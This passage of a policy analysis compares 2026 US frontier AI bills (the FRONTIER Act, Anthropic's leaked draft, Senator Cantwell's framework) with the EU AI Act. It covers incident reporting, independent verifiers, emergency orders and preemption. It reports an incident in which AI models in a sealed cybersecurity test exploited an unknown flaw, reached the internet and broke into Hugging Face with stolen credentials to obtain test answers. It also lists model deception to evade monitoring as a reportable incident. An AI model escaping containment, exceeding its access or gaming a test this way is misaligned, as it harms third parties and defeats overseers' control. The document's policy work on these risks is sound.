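| Frontier developer | Transparency reports; incident reports | No delay for transparency reports; the government has 180 days to set up a channel for incidents |
| Large | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration | One year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after a company qualifies, if later |
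| Very large | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | One year after the government licenses the first available IVO, or 90 days after a company qualifies, if later |

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers much the same subjects as California's, including the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments, but it only has to include assessments done under the developer's safety framework. Hazel does not need a framework, so it could publish a report with nothing about catastrophic risk. A laboratory that never releases a model would not have to publish a report.

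Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

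Only the second requires anyone to have been hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could seek up to $1 million from a developer in any tier for each day of a violation. If Hazel reported an incident ten days late, it could owe up to $10 million. California's transparency law sets no fine for a developer of Hazel's size.

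Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. To register, they must disclose their main owners and pay a fee. A large developer that trains or runs a frontier model without a current registration faces a fine of $10,000 a day.

The yearly compliance audit closely follows the rules on access, independence and payment in Illinois's SB 315. It is narrower, though, because the federal auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework, not its other reports and statements. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements should at least make the framework a better document to audit.

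The bill contradicts itself on how much of the audit report the government may see. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy on request, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which would include the audit report.

### How an IVO assessment works

An IVO's assessment covers the models a very large developer uses internally as well as those it releases, and the IVO must report at least every six months. Suppose an IVO sends a report on Fir on 1 March:

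1. The report goes to Fir and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Fir cannot revise or hide bad findings before the government sees them. It lists any deficiencies and the corrections the IVO recommends.
2. By 15 March (14 days), Fir tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of receiving that reply, or by 22 March, the IVO sends Fir a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
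4. By 31 March (30 days after the report), Fir sends the Under Secretary its own summary of the findings, with the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must publish the assessment, with redactions.

If the IVO decides that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. A similar but faster exchange follows. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

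The licensing rules give IVOs a reason to be strict and to report their doubts. An IVO must lose its license if models it verified are found to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer did not carry out. This helps counter the pressure on auditors to please the companies that pay them, but only if someone discovers that the safeguards were inadequate.

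### Weighing benefits against risks

When an IVO weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, it must consider how likely and how large the benefits and harms would be.

Suppose Fir's model is expected to save 2,000 lives through medical research, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills a million people. Expected deaths are 1,000, so the model passes. If the chance of an attack is really 1 in 400, expected deaths rise to 2,500 and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish these two probabilities, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgment.

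The standard has another weakness even if the numbers are right. It would not require Fir, which has already passed, to add a cheap safeguard that would reduce the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A duty of reasonable care, as in SB 1047, would probably require it, because a reasonable developer would not leave out a cheap precaution expected to save 900 lives. The federal standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. The Under Secretary could correct some of this through the minimum requirements for assessments.

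### If a developer ignores the advice

Fir must reply to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not require it to follow them. If Fir replied that it intended to do nothing, the IVO would record the response as inadequate, and Fir could still release the model. The penalties for very large developers cover refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing the reporting steps and misleading the government, but they do not cover poor safeguards.

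The bill's instructions for licensing and overseeing IVOs require the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". The phrase could be read as a power to compel developers, but the bill sets no penalty for a developer that refuses a correction.

Publicity would put some pressure on Fir, though Fir could redact the details of its safeguards. A published warning might also help people later injured by the model show in court that Fir had been careless. The government can force Fir to act only if the danger is great enough for an emergency order, and a model could have seriously inadequate safeguards without being that dangerous.

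*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that AI companies would weigh the benefits and risks of a release themselves, despite their strong incentive to release. Companies would make the final decision in every tier, but the objection applies less to the analysis in the top tier, where an IVO would make its own assessment and tell the government the result.

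### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore halt a training run or suspend a model that only the developer's staff use. The order could also be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access.

The Act allows two kinds of emergency order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after making a new finding based on current facts.

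Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Fir on 1 June. Fir must comply with the order's timetable and has until 11 June to request a hearing. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If Fir requests the hearing on the last day, the Secretary has until 11 July to decide. A final order issued on 12 July would last until 10 October. Without a final order, the provisional order would lapse by 16 July, and the Secretary could not issue a similar one without materially different facts.

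Fir could not ask a court to review the provisional order before 12 July, except on constitutional grounds. It could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise. Six weeks without ordinary court review is a long time for a company whose main product has been switched off, but letting a model run during litigation could be much worse if it really could cause mass casualties.

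The Secretary must tell Congress about each order within three days and lift it once the danger has passed. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and people who willfully violate one also face up to ten years in prison. The financial penalty alone might not stop Fir, whose revenue averages about $27 million a day.

The word "imminent" may restrict this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, so the harm could be years away. A Secretary who wanted to use the power broadly could argue that many advanced models already present such a risk. The sponsors could prevent this by requiring the harm itself to be likely to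 happen soon.

An order normally applies to modified versions of a model and to models derived from it. A derived model is one trained after the Secretary serves the order, in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without the rule on derived models, Fir could use a suspended model to train a near-copy and release that instead.

An order could not recall copies of Hazel's models that people had already downloaded. But the Secretary could order Hazel to stop distributing the weights, and this might also bind a website that knew about the order and kept working with Hazel to distribute them.

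Information may also fail to reach the Secretary. IVOs must refer imminent dangers, but only top-tier developers have to hire them. Parshall points out that incident reports from other developers go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on. A warning about Ginkgo or Hazel could therefore never reach the Secretary.

### Fable 5 and the exclusive route

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and also restricted a second model, Mythos 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 26 June the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies, but that Fable 5 remained blocked without explanation. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who was about to join OpenAI, called the administration's concerns legitimate but thought it was probably overreacting.

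The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, warned that businesses might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. It noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The increase shows what investors expected but doesn't establish whether customers switched.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block any other action taken on that ground. If the Act had been law in June, the Secretary could still have barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, since an order can target categories of people. But the order would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic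 could have had a hearing, and a provisional order served on 12 June would have expired by 27 July unless a final order replaced it.

The clause would not have prevented every version of the June action, because whether it applies depends on the government's reason. Officials could say they wanted to keep valuable technology from a rival country, which is a traditional purpose of export controls and does not require an imminent catastrophe. A developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, which is hard when the government gives no explanation.

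If the Commerce Secretary hesitated in a real emergency, the clause would also prevent any other official from using a different law to stop the model on the same ground. Parshall adds that the bill does not explain how Commerce should coordinate with the agencies that would defend computer networks, investigate the attack or respond militarily.

Meanwhile, a 2 June executive order set up a voluntary process that lets the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). In early August, officials said they had finished the detailed framework for these reviews but did not disclose its contents. The bill would leave companies free to take part in the reviews.

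### Preemption by subject

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill targets. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own use of AI. They could also regulate companies and people that use AI systems, as long as they did not regulate how developers train, test or release models. The June draft's threat to child-safety laws turned many groups against it, and these exceptions remove most of that threat.

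Under the FRONTIER Act, states cannot "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new obligations, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors clearly intend to displace those duties, so they should delete the word "new" or explain it.

On its face, the bill would let states pass some of the strictest parts of SB 1047, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. These are not rules about transparency, auditing or incident reporting. A state could forbid a dangerous release but could not require the developer to publish a safety plan. Companies would probably argue that such a ban conflicts with Congress's decision to leave releases to developers, and a court might agree.

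The clause would also remove existing duties from some companies without replacing them. For example, a profitable retailer with $20 billion in yearly revenue might spend $400 million on AI over three years, enough to train one frontier model. Under California law, it would be a large frontier developer and would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The federal bill would put it in the lowest tier because it spends less than $1 billion on AI, and California could no longer require the framework.

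ARI worries that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers. The sponsors describe all three subjects as limited to catastrophic risk, but the paragraph on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and mentions catastrophic harm only among the examples. If a state required developers of diagnostic models to report errors that injured patients, a developer could argue that federal law displaced the requirement. The sponsors could fix this by adding "catastrophic risk" to that paragraph.

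The timing is a more serious problem, because preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law, while many of the federal duties would start later. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, states would lose their power to enforce safety frameworks that day, but federal frameworks and audits would not be due until March 2028. The licensing rules for IVOs would be due in late August 2027, so the deadline for hiring one would probably fall no earlier than about August 2028. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office.

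Parshall also warns that a court could strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the ban on state laws standing. He blames the lack of a severability clause. But an ordinary severability clause would make that outcome more likely, because its purpose is to preserve the rest of a law. To prevent it, the sponsors would need a clause that ends preemption on any subject if a court strikes down the matching federal duty.

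### What the bill leaves out

The bill's incident channel accepts confidential reports from members of the public, so an engineer could use it to warn the government about her employer. But the bill has no whistleblower section and would not stop the employer from firing her if it found out. ARI and Parshall both want whistleblower protection added. Even if California's whistleblower rules survived, employees might have fewer enforceable violations to report once federal law displaced the state's transparency duties.

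The bill also has no section on developers' liability to people injured by their models. It doesn't create a new right to sue or protect developers from existing law, so negligence and product liability claims could continue. IVOs get nearly the same immunity as in the draft, so the victims of a disaster caused by Fir's model could sue Fir but usually not its IVO.

Parshall also criticizes the bill's lack of funding and investigative power. The bill appropriates nothing for the Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation, and gives that official no subpoena power. Registration fees may pay only for the registration system. For very large developers, however, the Under Secretary could demand the IVO's full report and supporting materials, and could order a new assessment after an incident, so Parshall overstates the problem in writing that the government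 would learn nothing beyond what developers volunteer. This criticism is much stronger for Ginkgo and Hazel.

### How companies and advocates responded

Some of the draft's critics changed their minds. Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Representative Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, said the bill was meaningfully better than the draft but that important issues remained. The office chose its quotations to promote the bill, so they are not a fair sample of opinion, but several include specific reservations.

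Fathom, which could qualify as a verifier itself, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification.

The technology industry's public response was milder than its attacks on SB 1047. TechNet said the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks and called the June draft "a constructive starting point". NetChoice's complaint that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets still applies, because the bill keeps both kinds of audit. Developers could redact trade secrets from published reports and make auditors read documents on company premises. IVO reports would be exempt from federal public-records requests. These protections address much of the complaint, but the government would still hold sensitive material that someone could steal.

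Open-weight developers have less to object to than they did in 2024. The bill neither requires a shutdown mechanism nor makes them responsible for what others do with fine-tuned copies. Their main risk is an emergency order, which could end a release and leave businesses that rely on the model without updates or support.

State legislators who opposed the draft's ban have a stronger complaint, because the narrower replacement still overrides the main frontier laws that states have passed. ARI also objects that the replacement has no end date.

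### The Hugging Face incident and containment

The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. According to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, the models were taking a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, identified Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a likely source of the test answers, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

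Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report this incident as a loss of control within 72 hours of learning of it. Parshall interprets "loss of control" to cover it but wants the sponsors to define the term, since a company could argue that it had not lost control of a model it could still switch off. The report would have gone to the Under Secretary in confidence. The bill doesn't require the company to warn the victim, so Hugging Face might have learned nothing from the report.

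Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, responded by proposing to add explicit guidelines on containment (keeping a model inside its test environment). He told an audience at CSIS that the bill already assumes developers will do a lot on containment, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). At the same event, Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face asked for better standardized disclosure. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) objected more broadly that companies were running risky tests without any legally enforceable containment standard.

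Subramanyam is right that the bill has a gap on containment. The subjects that a safety framework must cover include protecting model weights from theft but not keeping a model from escaping. The Under Secretary could probably add containment to the minimum requirements for frameworks, but would not have to. Congress could require the Under Secretary to set containment rules and update them every year. That would work better than writing technical methods into the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

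Other legislators wanted to go further. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for regular mandatory safety testing by independent bodies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. A competing proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also let federal authorities halt AI models, according to a news report republished by Representative Lieu's office.

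### Status in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after the House referred it to committee in July, and it does not appear to have had a committee vote by early December. Subramanyam had hoped that a committee would debate and amend it in September. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the chance of any AI safety law before the November election might be remote. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

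## Two competing proposals of October 2026: Anthropic's and Senator Cantwell's

By October 2026, the largest AI developers and many of their critics accepted that Congress should pass a frontier AI law. They broadly agreed that developers should publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside evaluation. They still disagreed about who could stop a dangerous model, who should oversee the evaluators, whether an agency could tighten the rules later, and how much state law should remain in force.

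On 7 October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a law that would keep a model off the market until it passed an independent audit. On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill by Anthropic that would instead require the government to get a judge's permission to block a model.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had shown its draft confidentially to congressional offices before Politico obtained it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said the draft represented the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic had promoted since June, and called its contents "sensible policies".

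The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. That list looks shorter than SB 53's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Politico's description is complete, the government could not block a model for helping people make nerve gas.

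Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the Commerce Department would have to make its case in a federal court and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim gives the most detailed criticism of these terms in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), an article for the AI policy publication Transformer. The table compares the FRONTIER Act with the terms that these three accounts describe.

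| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers | Evaluators who register with Commerce and certify themselves | Independent verification organizations (IVOs) that Commerce licenses |
| Who pays | The developer may, if payment does not depend on the results | The developer, which chooses its own IVO |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours of completing an assessment | Within 72 hours |
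| Stopping a model | Commerce must petition a federal court | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, and ordinary court review comes later |
| Rulemaking | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments |
| State laws preempted | Public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting; also suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting |

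Under both proposals, the developer can choose and pay the people who assess it. The payment rule therefore hardly distinguishes the two texts, though it attracted attention in news reports.

Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The containment provisions address the gap Representative Subramanyam wanted to fill in that act.

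### Who should be able to stop a model

Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", made a similar argument about court orders. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, also criticized the draft publicly.

Their argument rests partly on the instructions Anthropic's draft gives the court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so Commerce would have to persuade the judge from scratch and make its case independently of anything an evaluator had said. Courts usually give a federal agency some leeway on technical matters, and under the FRONTIER Act a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

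That could be very hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Commerce would therefore need its own evidence about a model its staff might never have examined.

The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He somewhat overstates the imbalance, because Commerce would have to show a risk of mass injury or enormous damage to get an order. But having to consider the harm of blocking the model would give a judge a reason to refuse an order even after Commerce had proved the danger.

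Whether the draft would make models harder to stop than they are today depends on which existing powers it would remove. The June action against Fable 5 relied on export controls, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft would leave those and other national security powers in place. His statement and Stanciuc's account can both be true only if the ban on other officials is limited to suspensions for catastrophic risk, as the similar clause in the FRONTIER Act is. The critics have a stronger case about the states, because Hashim reports that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

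Anthropic has good reasons to want a judge involved. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted, and the unexplained block on Fable 5 makes the company's fear of arbitrary treatment understandable. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so to win an unrelated concession. A court cannot easily review a private threat, but the threat is weaker if the official would need a judge to carry it out.

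Mowshowitz takes the danger of such threats seriously but thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI would be irreversible. A rough calculation supports him. Fir, the very large developer imagined earlier, earns about $27 million a day, so a mistaken ten-day suspension would cost it about $270 million in revenue. If the model might cause $1 billion of damage during those ten days, the suspension is worthwhile when the probability of that damage exceeds 27 percent. If it might cause $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.27 percent. The calculation ignores losses to Fir's customers, which could be large, but only enormous losses would change the result for the worst catastrophes.

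Cimino compared the draft's procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The comparison partly supports his critics. As Mowshowitz notes, the Secretary of Labor can ask a court for a temporary restraining order against an imminent workplace danger without first notifying the employer. A judge is involved, but the government can still act before the company can argue its case.

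Anthropic's draft involves a judge from the start, while the FRONTIER Act postpones most court review for about six weeks. Mowshowitz wants a formal power that a company could challenge quickly in court, so the FRONTIER Act does not fully satisfy him on this point either. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately but having the order lapse after about a week unless a judge extended it.

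### Evaluators without standards

Charlie Bullock, who praised the FRONTIER Act, expects self-certified auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as quoted by Hashim. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still have influence over its IVO. But Commerce would set standards for technical qualifications and independence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and an IVO that approved inadequate safeguards could lose its license. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could hardly discipline a lenient evaluator, because it would have no power to define a competent evaluation.

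Another weakness is that the reporting deadline could let an evaluator wait weeks to report a danger. Suppose an evaluator assesses Fir from 1 May to 12 June and discovers on 8 May that the model can help beginners make a dangerous pathogen. If the 72 hours begin only when the assessment ends, the evaluator has until 15 June to tell Commerce, 38 days after the discovery. It could report sooner, but its client would probably prefer it to wait. Starting the 72 hours at the discovery would fix this.

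The lack of rulemaking is harder to fix with a small edit. Bullock had valued the rulemaking powers more than anything else in the Great American AI Act draft. Anthropic's draft would preempt many of the state laws while leaving Commerce unable to raise the federal standard. Only Congress could then raise it, and Congress has yet to pass any frontier AI law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing so many state protections should at least be able to change over time.

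Anthropic is in a poor position to defend a fixed law. Its co-founder Jack Clark has said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, might arrive next year. A developer that expects its technology to change that quickly should want an agency that can update the rules.

### Anthropic's answer

Cimino responded within days of the leak. In the statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's framework in the form of a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. His answers varied in how much they conceded:

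- **State law.** Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The new text would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The existing text already left room for state whistleblower laws and common-law liability, he said.
- **Blocking a model.** Cimino defended the role of the courts but agreed that the burden of proof should not be so high that the government never used the power. He promised further discussion, not a change.
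- **Size of the harm.** He said the thresholds came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The promised change on state law would leave room for California's new scheme for designating auditors and for a state shutdown rule like the one in SB 1047. But a state that could set standards for evaluators might still be unable to require developers to hire one.

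Cimino also said Anthropic included preemption because some members of Congress have deep reservations about any bill that does not limit regulation at the state or federal level. Representative Obernolte had sought the same bargain. In June, Anthropic had urged Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Mowshowitz thinks the draft did not meet that condition, and its lack of standards for evaluators makes it difficult to disagree.

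Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than Cimino on 7 December. He said he had not read the text, that his team had exceeded its task by turning concepts into a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also said the company's position had not changed. That seems inconsistent with the spokesperson's October statement, which presented the bill as a fair expression of the company's proposals and urged Congress to act on them.

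### Senator Cantwell's framework

Cantwell's plan would give the government much more control over releases. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls on NIST, the federal standards agency, to write and regularly update measurable, enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement, and agents that escape secure test environments. A developer could release a covered model only after an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards.

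This is stricter than the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer could release a model even after its IVO had found the safeguards inadequate. It is also stricter in one respect than SB 1047, which barred risky releases but let the developer make the initial judgment about risk.

Cantwell's audits would be adequacy assessments, but NIST would decide in advance what counts as adequate, so auditors would not have to weigh benefits against risks, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. NIST would instead have to turn unsettled science into measurable tests. If the ban on unaudited releases began before NIST finished, developers could not release any covered models, but if the ban began afterwards, a slow standards process would leave the public unprotected.

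Cantwell wants accountability through "disclosure, oversight and consequences", but Congress would still have to set the penalties and define which models the law covers. It would also have to decide who imposes the penalties, because NIST mainly develops standards and has little experience of policing companies.

Cantwell expects the government to do some of the testing itself. At an earlier hearing, she argued that federal agencies should lead testing, with help from the National Laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Government scientists have an advantage over private auditors because some tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, may depend on classified knowledge that the auditors lack.

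The framework also proposes special standards for open-source models, to reduce catastrophic misuse while giving developers clear guidance. An audit before release especially suits these models because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. But requiring one would burden open-source developers more than others if NIST's standards required safeguards to survive retraining.

Cantwell's six principles extend beyond frontier safety to children, workers, public-private partnerships and international cooperation. None of their headings mentions state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and companies, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules. Cantwell would therefore have to either add preemption and risk losing the groups that opposed it in the June draft,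 or find votes without it.

On the day Cantwell released her framework, a House Democrat separately proposed a draft liability bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Positions by December 2026

Anthropic appears not to have published a revised bill by early December. Instead, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei had earlier described embedded evaluators as having employee-like access, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. This access would partly address Mowshowitz's worry about how much the government can see inside a company,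 provided the evaluators could report what they saw.

The speed limits would be a much larger change than any of the leaked draft's main terms, because they would restrict how developers build AI as well as what they publish or release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

His approach to the states also seems to have changed. In *AI*, a commentary on the essay, Parekh (2026) describes it as offering "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would let states add stricter rules. The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act would both set a ceiling on several subjects. A floor would remove state legislators' strongest objection, but also what Republicans such as Obernolte wanted in return for federal duties.

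*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. EconoTimes cites an earlier warning from the investor David Sacks that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. That objection is weaker against rules with high revenue and spending thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act's, than against a rule based on computing power alone.

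OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, proposes a national framework based on what state frontier laws have in common, and a stronger CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The plan relies on private assessors and rejects a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. It also noted that OpenAI did not turn the liability principle into a workable standard, and that the other duties would have little force without such a standard.

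Anthropic also split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The preemption clause in Anthropic's leaked draft would probably have blocked that requirement, which gives the company another reason to rewrite the clause.

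Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Cantwell, who has chaired the Commerce Committee before, will probably have more influence over the Senate's bill than Anthropic's draft does. She has worked with Republican Senator Mike Rounds on a letter urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defense. To enact a ban on unaudited releases, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

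## The European Union: separate instruments for separate duties

The European Union has one broad AI law, but it keeps several parts of its frontier rules elsewhere. The AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses, such as in hiring software, and has a chapter on general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the duties in that chapter. Whistleblower protection comes from a general 2019 directive.

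| Part | Where it is | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | AI Act, Article 53 | All developers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for open-source ones |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, security | AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Detailed safety framework, outside evaluation | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Nobody, unless they sign |
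| Whistleblower protection | Directive 2019/1937, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to AI | Employers, through each country's own law |
| Power to restrict or recall a model | AI Act, Article 93 | Developers of general-purpose models |

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 operations (European Commission, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*). The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data (European Commission, *Article 53*). American frontier bills mostly leave copyright and training data to other laws.

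The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so it covers about fifteen more models on Epoch AI's May 2026 list.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a smaller model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must update the threshold as technical progress requires and is now reviewing it. This flexibility addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047, which could not cover a cheap but dangerous model. However, a developer below the threshold cannot be sure that it will stay outside the heavier rules.

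The EU AI Act has no revenue test either. Hazel, the hypothetical open-weight laboratory that spends $3 billion and earns almost nothing, would owe only basic duties under the FRONTIER Act but the full set of duties in Europe.

Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four main duties for these models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from California's SB 53, because a developer in Europe that keeps a weak safety commitment may still have broken the law.

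The EU's concept of systemic risk is also broader than catastrophic risk in the American bills, because it includes serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. CSIS concluded that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

### Where the open-source exemption stops

Developers do not have to prepare the two sets of documentation if they release a model under a free and open-source license and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

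The exemption ends completely if the model has systemic risk. The EU therefore relieves open developers of paperwork while their models are small, but treats a frontier model the same whether its developer sells access or gives the weights away. This approach is defensible, but it faces the main unresolved objection to SB 1047, which is that an open developer has to mitigate risks in a model it can no longer change.

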